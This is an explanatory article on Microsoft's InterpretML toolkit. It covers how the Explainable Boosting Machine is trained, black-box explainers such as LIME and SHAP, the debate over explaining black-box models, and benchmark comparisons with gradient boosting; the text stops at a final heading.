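# InterpretML, the 2019 toolkit for interpretable machine learning by Harsha Nori and colleagues

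## What InterpretML is and why it joins two kinds of explanation

InterpretML is an open-source Python package for training machine-learning models that people can read and for explaining models that they cannot. Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana, all at Microsoft, described it in a short 2019 paper, *InterpretML*. The project's repository page lists the four as equal contributors. Microsoft released the code under the permissive MIT licence.

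Nori, then a data scientist at Microsoft, presented the package with Jenkins and Caruana at an O'Reilly conference in *Unified tooling for machine learning interpretability*. Nori later became director of research engineering for Aether, Microsoft's internal group on AI, engineering and ethics, and has since moved on to language models. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) studied how these models handle medical diagnosis as a series of steps.

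InterpretML works mainly on tabular data, where each row is one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. The most accurate methods for such data usually combine many decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions about the features. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

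A model made of hundreds of decision trees is too complex for a person to follow. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is easy to follow but often less accurate. In their conference talk, Nori and colleagues started from this trade-off and described two ways to reduce it, which were to make the readable models more accurate or to find ways to explain the accurate ones. InterpretML offers both. A glass-box model has a structure that a person can read, so the model is its own explanation. A black-box explainer can explain any model using only its inputs and outputs. Either can give a global explanation of how a model behaves over all its inputs, or a local explanation of why it made a particular prediction.

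### The asthma rule

The case that motivated much of this work comes from medicine. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story of a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The idea was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a linear model that outputs a probability. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case, here a patient who died, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

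Another method in the project learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. But the predictions were meant to help decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

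The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix this, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about other patterns the networks had learned that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care. So the researchers went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the fix was to change one weight.

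Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a readable model of the type from which InterpretML's main model descends. It produced a graph of risk for each feature. Asthma again lowered the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not flagged the last two, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset had no patients in that range. Apparently whoever coded the records had entered every normal rate as zero. An expert could repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk.

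This is good evidence that an accurate model can be dangerous in a way that no accuracy score on the same data will show. It is weaker evidence that glass-box models are better than black-box explainers, since nobody in the 1990s project had LIME or SHAP to run on the neural networks, and a modern explainer might well have exposed the asthma effect. To recognize the problem, someone reading the model also had to know that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient. The graphs show associations, and Caruana and colleagues left it to medical experts to work out the causes.

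### What the package contains

The developers list four kinds of glass-box model on the repository page. Linear and logistic regression have one weight per feature. A small decision tree can be read from top to bottom. A decision rule list is a series of if-then statements. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which first appeared in this package, is a sum of learned curves, one per feature, plus some terms that each depend on two features.

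There are also four black-box explainers, and they answer rather different questions.

LIME gives local explanations. It takes one row of data, makes many slightly altered copies, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the predictions. The user gets a weight for each feature, which can be read like a weight in any linear model but is valid only near that row. LIME alters the copies at random, which causes problems. The developers warn in InterpretML's *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations* that the results are sometimes unstable and depend heavily on how LIME alters the data.

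SHAP also starts from a single prediction. It divides the gap between that prediction and a baseline among the features; the baseline may be, as in Alibi's *Kernel SHAP*, the average prediction over the training data. The division follows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take values from background data, then feature $i$ receives

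$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Feature $i$'s share is a weighted average of how much the output moves when the feature is added to each possible group of other features. The shares add up exactly to the gap. Because 14 features form 16,384 possible groups, a general-purpose version estimates the shares from a sample of groups. It is still comparatively slow, according to InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, though much faster versions exist for particular types of model, such as trees. Users can also combine the local values over many rows into a global explanation.

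Partial dependence gives a global explanation directly. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* defines it as the expected prediction when one or two features take fixed values and the others vary as they do in the data. To estimate it for age, one sets everyone's age to 20, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. InterpretML draws the resulting curve from ten points by default. The method's weakness is that features are often correlated. Setting everyone's age to 20 creates 20-year-olds with doctorates and long careers, and their predictions count as much as any others in the average. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, from the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, makes the same point and calls such rows "absurd data points".

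Morris sensitivity analysis is a cheap way to find out which features matter at all. It changes one feature at a time by a step $\Delta$ and records the effect on the model $f$,

$$EE_i(x)=\frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_d)-f(x)}{\Delta}$$

from a number of different starting points $x$. For each feature it returns two numbers, which PyApprox's *Morris Screening* writes as $\mu^*$ and $\sigma$: the average size of the effect, and its spread. A large spread means that the same step has different effects in different places. That can happen because the feature's effect is not a straight line, or because it depends on another feature, and the method cannot distinguish the two, as the developers acknowledge in InterpretML's *Morris Sensitivity Analysis*. They recommend it for picking out features that deserve a closer look.

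### The design, and an example

Nori and colleagues designed InterpretML around four principles. The first is to make methods easy to compare, because interpretability research was young, every method had drawbacks, and users would need to try several. The second, "Stay true to the source", is to use the reference version of each algorithm where possible. The third is to work with other packages instead of rebuilding them, so InterpretML calls the existing lime, shap and SALib libraries for three of its explainers and follows the conventions of scikit-learn, which most Python users in the field already know. The fourth is to let users take one part without the rest. For example, someone can compute a slow explanation on a server without installing the software that draws the charts.

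The interface that follows from this is small. Every method is an "explainer" that produces an "explanation", an object holding both the data and the charts. A user trains a glass-box model with `fit`, calls `explain_global` or `explain_local`, and passes what comes back to `show`. The developers' standard example is the Adult Income data, which has 14 features for 32,561 people and asks whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. In outline:

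```python
ebm = ExplainableBoostingClassifier()
ebm.fit(people, earns_over_50k)

overall = ebm.explain_global()
first_five = ebm.explain_local(new_people[:5])

show(overall)                       # one explanation
show([overall, logistic_overall])   # two, side by side
```

Here `logistic_overall` is the global explanation of a logistic regression trained on the same people. The first `show` displays the features ranked by importance, with a menu for opening each feature's curve. In the paper's version of the example, the curve for age climbs steeply between 20 and 50, and a local explanation shows that one person's prediction depends mostly on capital gains. In *Getting Started*, InterpretML's developers suggest checking the curves for race and gender for signs of bias. This is sensible, but a model with a flat curve for race could still be biased, because other features can carry much of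 the same information. Because the model is a glass box, the user can also change it. In InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, a single command prevents the age curve from ever falling.

The second `show` applies the principle of comparison by displaying a list of explanations together in a dashboard. This works only where the software can run a small local server, such as on the user's own laptop. The version for cloud notebooks has no full dashboard, according to InterpretML's *Visualizations*.

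The developers use the same data to demonstrate black-box explanation in InterpretML's *Explain Blackbox Classifiers*. They first apply principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them, and then train a random forest on the mixtures. This produces a system that nobody could read directly. LIME and SHAP each explain its predictions for five people, while Morris analysis and partial dependence describe it as a whole. All four methods use the same commands as before.

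The example also uses a misleading baseline. SHAP needs a baseline to compare people with, and the developers give it one invented person who has the median value in every column. Each occupation has its own column, marked 1 or 0, and no occupation covers half the people in the data, so the median in each of these columns is 0 and the invented person has no occupation. The SHAP values are therefore based on comparing each real person with an impossible one, and a newcomer couldn't tell this from the chart.

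Microsoft Research's *Creating AI glass boxes*, which announced the release, recommended checking explanations against one another for consistency to judge how far to trust them. Disagreement is a reason to look closer, but agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because LIME, SHAP and partial dependence all rely on the model's predictions for artificial rows and can all go wrong in the same way.

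### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already argued against using one of InterpretML's two kinds of explanation, the explanation of black box models, for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she wrote that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, which is a lot for parole decisions.

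An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are both correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to use age in a nonlinear way that a linear model would miss. The journalists' model could therefore have used race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not.

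Rudin's alternative is to use readable models from the start. She argues that they usually lose little or no accuracy on tables with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but that being able to read the results and fix the data brought significant gains. The following year, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allowed black boxes in high-stakes decisions only where "absolutely necessary", and said it was unclear whether they ever are.

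"Must be wrong" is too strong for some of the methods in InterpretML. It fits LIME, which builds a stand-in for the model. But a partial dependence curve is an average of the model's own predictions, and can be correct as an average. The mistake is to read it as an account of how the model works. Rudin proposed calling such things "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would settle much of the disagreement, though people could still misread them.

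Although InterpretML supports both kinds of explanation, Caruana's advice in the 2020 slides *Explanation & Interpretability* was to use a glass box if you have the training data and are building the model yourself, because its explanations are exact and its errors can be edited out. Caruana wrote that black-box explainers are the only option for people who don't have the training data, have received a finished model, must use a particular type of black box, or need to understand a long pipeline from end to end.

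The two positions conflict when a finished model comes from outside. COMPAS is such a model, and it is also Rudin's best example of an explanation that misled people. Rudin would use policy to stop courts from relying on secret models where a readable one does as well. But an auditor facing a secret model today can't wait for that policy and, as Caruana rightly says, needs a black-box explainer. Rudin is still right that the explainer may be inaccurate, so it is reasonable to treat its output as a lead to check, for instance by changing only the suspect feature and seeing whether the model's output changes.

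InterpretML's uniform design also has a drawback, since the same `show` command displays both exact explanations and estimates, and the user has to remember which is which. An EBM's chart of feature contributions shows the arithmetic that produced the prediction, while LIME's chart shows an estimate of it.

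## How the Explainable Boosting Machine works

As a formula, the sum of curves that makes up an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value for a case with these features. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, $E[y]$ is the probability of a yes. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the constant starting point for every case. The value of feature $j$ is $x_j$, and $f_j$ is that feature's shape function, a curve with a height for each value. Each $f_{ij}$ is a pairwise interaction, which depends on two features and appears as a heat map on a chart. The second sum covers only the pairs that training selects.

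The link function $g$ puts the outcome on a scale where the model can add up its curves. When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, $g$ usually leaves it unchanged. But a probability must stay between 0 and 1, and a sum of curves can fall outside that range. So for yes-or-no outcomes, $g$ converts the probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a total $s$ back into a probability.

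### From smooth curves to boosted trees

Without the pair terms, this is a generalized additive model (GAM), which statisticians have used for decades. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) extended linear models by replacing each weighted feature with a smooth curve. Statisticians usually built these curves from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly.

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared splines with small decision trees as ways to represent the curves in a generalized additive model (GAM). In one example, the strength of concrete rose almost in a straight line with the amount of cement but followed complicated curves for water and age, so a linear model's slopes would have been misleading. They also compared ways of fitting the curves. Backfitting, the traditional method, fits a whole curve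 to what the other curves leave unexplained, then discards it and fits it again on the next pass. Gradient boosting keeps the existing curves and adds corrections to them. The most accurate GAMs came from boosting with averages of very small trees, each with two to four leaves (end points).

These models were still less accurate than random forests, which can use features in combination. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) therefore added a limited number of terms for pairs of features and called the result GA²M. A model of this type later showed the asthma effect in the pneumonia data. Nori and colleagues describe the EBM as a fast implementation of GA²M.

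### Training

Training starts by sorting each feature's values into bins. For example, one bin might hold everyone aged 34 or 35. By default, a numerical feature gets up to 1,024 bins with about the same number of rows in each, according to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, InterpretML's reference page for the version that predicts quantities. Binning saves time and memory by limiting the number of places where a tree can split the data. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins and found that this rarely hurt accuracy.

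The curves then grow together. In outline, the original procedure is:

```
set every curve to zero
repeat for many rounds:
    for each feature j:
        errors  = actual values - current predictions
        tree    = tiny tree predicting the errors from feature j alone
        curve j = curve j + 0.04 * tree
```

Suppose the model predicts monthly rents and training has reached the floor area feature. The tiny tree has two leaves, so it makes one cut, say at 60 square metres. The current errors average +10 above the cut, meaning the predictions are 10 too low, and −10 below it. The tree outputs these two averages, and the learning rate, 0.04 by default, scales them down, so the curve rises by 0.4 for the larger flats and falls by 0.4 for the smaller ones. Training then moves to the next feature. If the tree for floor area made the same cut every turn and nothing else changed, halving the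 error would take 17 turns.

The steps are small because features are often correlated. If two features were exact copies of each other, a learning rate of 1 would let the first remove all the error that either could explain, leaving the second with a flat curve. At 0.04, the first removes 4% of that error and the second removes 4% of what is left. Over many rounds, the first accounts for 51% of their combined contribution and the second for 49%. This is why Nori and colleagues wrote that the order of the features does not matter, and why they expected the rotation to limit the effect of correlation.

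Since every tree uses a single feature, all the trees for floor area add up to a function of floor area alone. A thousand of them reduce to one table with a number for each bin. This is the main difference from ordinary gradient boosting, whose trees mix features and so don't reduce to one table per feature.

The software sets aside 15% of the rows and stops training when the error on them has not improved for 100 rounds.

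After the single-feature curves are finished, the next step is to handle pairs of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, too many to fit a full surface to each. Lou and colleagues designed a shortcut called FAST, which uses the errors that remain after the curves are fitted. For each pair, FAST makes one cut on each feature, dividing the cases into four groups, and predicts the average error in each group. It tries all combinations of cuts and scores the pair by the smallest sum of squared errors that any combination leaves.

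For example, suppose the remaining errors average +5 for new flats in the centre and old flats in the suburbs, and −5 for old flats in the centre and new flats in the suburbs. If the four groups are equally large, the errors average zero across all new flats, all old flats, all central flats and all suburban flats. No single-feature curve can help, but a separate correction for each group removes these average errors.

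FAST keeps running totals, so it can check each combination of cuts without going back through the data. On an artificial problem with 10,000 rows, it ranked all the pairs in under a second, while Grove, probably the most accurate method at the time, took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the problem's 11 true interactions at the top and the last one below a pair that doesn't interact. It did much worse with many features and few rows. With 100 features, it needed a million rows or more for a reasonably good ranking.

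Correlation can also mislead FAST. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature correlate strongly with a relevant one, FAST proposed a pair containing the irrelevant feature. They argue that this does little harm, because the false pair quickly lost weight once they began boosting the selected pairs together. Their design keeps the single-feature curves fixed while boosting the pairs. By default, InterpretML selects nine pairs for every ten features.

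Finally, the software repeats the training on different random samples of the rows, 16 times by default, and averages the results, which is known as bagging. This takes time but leaves the model just as readable, because an average of sums of curves is still a sum of curves. Bagging also smooths the curves, and the spread among the versions provides the error bars on the charts.

### A prediction, term by term

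Here is an invented example in which a small EBM estimates whether someone has a high income.

| Term | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---:|
| Intercept | −1.2 |
| Age: 45 | +0.5 |
| Education: 16 years | +1.8 |
| Age and education together | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 |

Log-odds of 1.0 correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The local explanation shows these contributions as sorted bars. It is exact because the model does no other computation, so anyone with the tables could reproduce the prediction with a calculator.

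The bars add up in log-odds, so the same bar can change the probability by very different amounts. In this example, adding education after the intercept and age raises the probability from 0.33 to 0.75. For someone already at log-odds of 3, the same +1.8 would raise it only from 0.95 to 0.99.

To make a prediction, an EBM finds the right bin for each term, looks up the bin's number and adds the numbers together. This makes prediction fast and the explanation exact. Nori and colleagues counted EBMs among the fastest models at prediction, though slower to train than similar methods.

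An exact explanation can still be too long to read. Brandon Greenwell, who wrote the ebm package for R, trained an EBM on data about insurance customers with 85 features. Greenwell reports in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that the default settings produced 162 terms, made up of 85 curves and 77 pairs. Ordinary gradient boosting can ignore a useless feature, but EBM training rotates through all the features, so each one gets a term. Greenwell concludes that an EBM with hundreds or thousands of terms becomes much less transparent.

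### The change of defaults in 2024

The 2019 algorithm updated features strictly in rotation. InterpretML's developers added an alternative in May 2023 and made it the default in version 0.5.1, on February 8, 2024. Training now mixes the rotation with greedy steps, which update whichever feature would reduce the error most. It also begins with what the developers call smoothing, several hundred heavily restrained rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. The same version changed the boosting method and how FAST scores pairs, according to InterpretML's *Releases*.

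The developers made these changes for accuracy and smoother curves, but they warn on the reference page that greedy steps and smoothing may change the learned curves. By default, `greedy_ratio` is 10, which means training takes ten greedy steps for each step of the rotation. Most steps therefore no longer follow the rule that Nori and colleagues said protects against correlated features. Users can set `greedy_ratio` to 0 to get something close to the old behaviour. A newcomer could easily miss the change, since the project's general description, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still presents training as a pure rotation.

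The change matters because of an earlier experiment. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared a fully greedy EBM with the regular one on data about reoffending by defendants in Florida. The two were almost equally accurate, but the regular EBM showed clear effects of race and gender, while the greedy one showed little or none. The researchers' explanation is that greedy training gives most of the credit to a few strong features, which can absorb the effect of a weaker feature that correlates with them. Someone checking the greedy model for racial bias would have seen a flat curve for race and could have missed the effect that the regular EBM showed.

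The greedy model also did worse for some small groups. Its loss, a measure of error, was only 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. This evidence is weak, because the data included only 31 Asian defendants and the greedy model did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The experiment tested a purely greedy model, without the smoothing that InterpretML now uses. Still, the experiment gives users a reason to train both ways and compare the curves before concluding that a feature has no effect.

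### What an exact curve leaves open

An EBM's curves describe one model exactly, but other models with different curves may fit the same data equally well. The simplest cause is correlated features. If two features always rise together, a model can put the whole effect on either curve or split it between them without changing its predictions on such data.

This can also happen when a user tries to control the shape of a curve. InterpretML can force a curve never to fall, but the developers advise doing so after training. If the user imposes the rule during training, boosting may compensate through a correlated feature, which makes the violation harder to see. A correction made after training applies only to the single-feature curve, so a pair term that includes the feature can still make the prediction fall.

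Effects can also move between curves and pairs. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the example of two yes-or-no features and an outcome that is 1 only when both are 1. One way to write this model is as a pair term with no single-feature effects at all. Another is to start from a baseline of 0.25 and give each feature an effect of its own:

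| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair term only | Baseline | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Remaining pair term | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The predictions are identical, but a reader of the first version would conclude that neither feature matters by itself.

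Lengerich and colleagues propose choosing, among such versions, the one whose pair terms contain only what single-feature curves cannot express. Their algorithm, purification, subtracts the average of each row in the pair's table from that row and adds it to the matching point on the single-feature curve. It does the same with the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages zero, leaving all predictions unchanged. In a different kind of tree model trained on Californian house prices, the pair term for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until they purified it.

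EBMs need purification less than most models, because training finishes the single-feature curves before it starts on the pairs. But purification still changed some of the curves considerably, including the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in a model of deaths in intensive care. Purification averages over rows and columns, and its result is unique for a given set of weights but somewhat different for another set. The right weights are the true frequencies of each combination of values, which one can only estimate.

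The choice of algorithm affects the curves too. Chang and colleagues compared GAMs on ten datasets and found four kinds with practically equal average accuracy. On the reoffending data, a spline model showed risk growing strongly with length of stay, while a model that penalizes changes in the curve showed no effect.

They argue that trees are a better choice than splines because trees can follow sudden jumps. In intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for a measure of lung function dropped sharply at 332, the average value, because doctors seldom measured it in healthier patients and someone had filled the gaps with the average. The spline model smoothed the drop away. The EBM also found dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attributed to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

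The lung-function result is convincing because it has a known cause at exactly that value, but the blood-pressure result is less convincing. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, using the same patients' features, the tree models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so at least some of the pattern may come from the method. The EBM scored about the same as splines, and well below two other methods, in tests of how well each algorithm recovered known curves in the worst case.

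Nor can any of these curves show causation, as the asthma effect in the pneumonia data made clear.

### Confidence intervals for the curves

Even if the form of the model is right, a new sample of data would give somewhat different curves. The usual way to measure this is to retrain on many resamples, which is slow and has little theory behind it for EBMs. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, offer an alternative that changes how the trees combine. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree $t_b$ to the curve, scaled by the learning rate $\lambda$. Their method takes a running average:

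$$\hat f_b=\frac{b-1}{b}\,\hat f_{b-1}+\frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b$$

With more rounds, the curve approaches a limit that is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. The researchers use the weights and the amount of noise to calculate a confidence interval at each point of the curve without retraining. The averaging also shrinks the curve, to half its proper height when $\lambda$ is 1, so the basic version of the method scales it back up.

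In tests on artificial data with 5 to 20 features, the new 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while those from retraining ordinary EBMs contained it only 29% to 51% of the time. But the new intervals were five to seven times as wide, and the new models were less accurate. With 20 features, their typical error was 1.00, compared with 0.58 for ordinary EBMs.

The theory assumes that the truth is a sum of single-feature curves without sudden jumps, and that the noise is equally large everywhere. The drop at 332 violates the assumption about jumps, although one of the artificial test curves also had a jump and the intervals for the overall prediction were still reliable. The theory also limits how much features may overlap. The fastest version requires almost no overlap, which excludes the cases where it is hardest to separate the features' effects. A slower version allows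 more overlap. Fang and colleagues have not yet extended the method to pair terms or yes-or-no outcomes, so it does not yet apply to a default EBM that predicts who will die of pneumonia or who earns a high income.

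## How accurate the Explainable Boosting Machine is

InterpretML's developers claim on the project's repository page that EBMs are as accurate as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. If so, people with tabular data lose no accuracy by choosing a model they can interpret. The claim holds up well for random forests, but whether it holds for gradient boosting depends on the data and how much tuning is done.

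Much of the evidence consists of AUROC scores. As a formula, AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\sum_{j\in -}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and $s$ is the model's score for a case. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three survivors' scores, and 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

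AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that predicts double everyone's true risk has the same AUROC as one that predicts the risks correctly, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that a predicted risk of 20% is correct. Unlike accuracy, AUROC is still useful when positive cases are rare. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that labels every transaction legitimate is 99.9% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

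### The project's own tables

In 2019 Nori and colleagues compared the EBM on five datasets with four other models, including those from XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular software packages for gradient boosting.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | EBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.916 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
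| Telecom churn | 7,043 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Credit fraud | 284,807 | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.975 |

The EBM was best or tied for best on four datasets. On credit fraud it came third, behind XGBoost and logistic regression.

All the models ran with their default settings, which probably suited LightGBM badly on the credit fraud data. It scored 0.685 there, while XGBoost, which works on the same principle, scored 0.981. Anyone who saw such a low score in practice would change the settings. The EBM's defaults may have held it back too, since Nori and colleagues had chosen them for speed. For the best accuracy, they recommended much more bagging and a lower learning rate.

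The developers later published a revised table on the repository page. It leaves out LightGBM and gives a spread for each score. The same table appears in ecosyste.ms' *interpret*, a copy of the page from May 2026.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 0.895 ± 0.030 | 0.890 ± 0.008 | 0.851 ± 0.018 | 0.898 ± 0.013 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 ± 0.005 | 0.992 ± 0.009 | 0.992 ± 0.010 | 0.995 ± 0.006 |
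| Telecom churn | 0.849 ± 0.005 | 0.824 ± 0.004 | 0.828 ± 0.010 | 0.852 ± 0.006 |
| Adult income | 0.907 ± 0.003 | 0.903 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.001 | 0.928 ± 0.002 |
| Credit fraud | 0.979 ± 0.002 | 0.950 ± 0.007 | 0.981 ± 0.003 | 0.981 ± 0.003 |

The EBM is now best or tied for best on all five datasets. But the largest change is in logistic regression's score on telecom churn, which rises from 0.804 to 0.849, and the developers do not explain this on the page. With the higher score, logistic regression, a plain linear model, comes within about 0.003 of the EBM on four of the five datasets. On heart disease, the difference between the two models' scores is a tenth of the spread in logistic regression's score.

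These four datasets support Rudin's view that readable models often lose little or no accuracy, but they support it as much for logistic regression as for the EBM. When a linear model does about as well as boosted trees, the data probably contain few curves or interactions that a more flexible model could use, so they can't be used to test whether an EBM would miss any. Only the adult income dataset allows a real test, and on it the EBM did about as well as XGBoost, with both beating logistic regression by about 0.02. This is a good result for the EBM, but one dataset is too few to support a general claim.

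### A larger test

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a much more demanding benchmark, *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, removing duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. The 500-row minimum would exclude the heart disease and breast cancer data in InterpretML's tables.

They tested 16 kinds of model. For most, they tried the default settings and 200 random combinations of other settings. The EBM got fair treatment, since Paul Koch, one of InterpretML's creators, advised them on it. A few of its training runs also went past the one-hour limit, which helped it slightly.

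To combine the results, Erickson and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two models play a match on a dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If one model's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected win rate is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning 91% of matches. A random forest with default settings is set at 1000 points. Each entry in the last column below is a weighted average of models with different settings. CatBoost is another gradient boosting package.

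| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform equally well. Tuning adds 244 points to LightGBM but only 34 to the EBM, so a tuned LightGBM should beat a tuned EBM on 77% of datasets, or 80% with ensembling as well. The EBM probably gains less because tuning cannot change its basic form. LightGBM can grow larger trees that combine many features, while a standard EBM combines at most two features at a time.

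Even the tie at default settings is partly due to LightGBM's weak defaults. CatBoost with default settings is 230 points ahead of the default EBM, which means winning 79% of matches. The EBM does beat random forests, as the developers claim, and it does so in every column. It is also far ahead of linear models, which do much worse here than in the project's own tables.

Elo measures how often a model beats others, but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset. On average, it was 14.4% lower than the tuned and ensembled EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than the linear model's. For yes-or-no outcomes, they define error as 1 minus AUROC. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.900, reducing its error by 14.4% would raise the AUROC to about 0.914, a difference many users would accept for a model they can check.

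The EBM does relatively better at classification than at predicting quantities. In *New LBs*, Lennart Purucker posted separate ratings for the 38 classification datasets from around the time of the launch. The default EBM is rated 1265 on these and the default LightGBM 1198, so the EBM should win about 60% of matches between them. With tuning, LightGBM leads by 1463 to 1295.

All of these ratings are for several EBMs averaged together, rather than a single readable one. TabArena splits the training data into eight parts, trains eight models that each leave out a different part, and averages their predictions. If the models predict a quantity, the average is still a sum of curves, but it can have many more pair terms than one EBM, because each EBM may select different pairs. If they predict probabilities, the average is generally not a sum of curves in log-odds.

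The averaging may also widen the gap, because an EBM already averages several versions of itself and has less to gain from more. Erickson and colleagues found that all models scored worse without the eight-part scheme, and that the rankings shifted in favour of models with built-in ensembling. Someone who trains one EBM and one LightGBM model might therefore see a smaller difference than TabArena's.

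The leaderboard has changed since 2025. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied it on June 10, 2026, lists the tuned and ensembled EBM with an Elo rating of 1272 and LightGBM with 1433, which gives LightGBM a win rate of 72%. Elo ratings depend on which models are included, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that EBMs have improved. TabArena updated the leaderboard again in August.

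TabPFN-3, a neural network that learns from a vast number of other tables before it sees the user's data, had a rating of 1673 without any tuning, about 400 points above the EBM. Gradient boosting was the natural standard of accuracy in 2019, but a model that matches it is no longer among the most accurate.

### Why other studies favour the EBM

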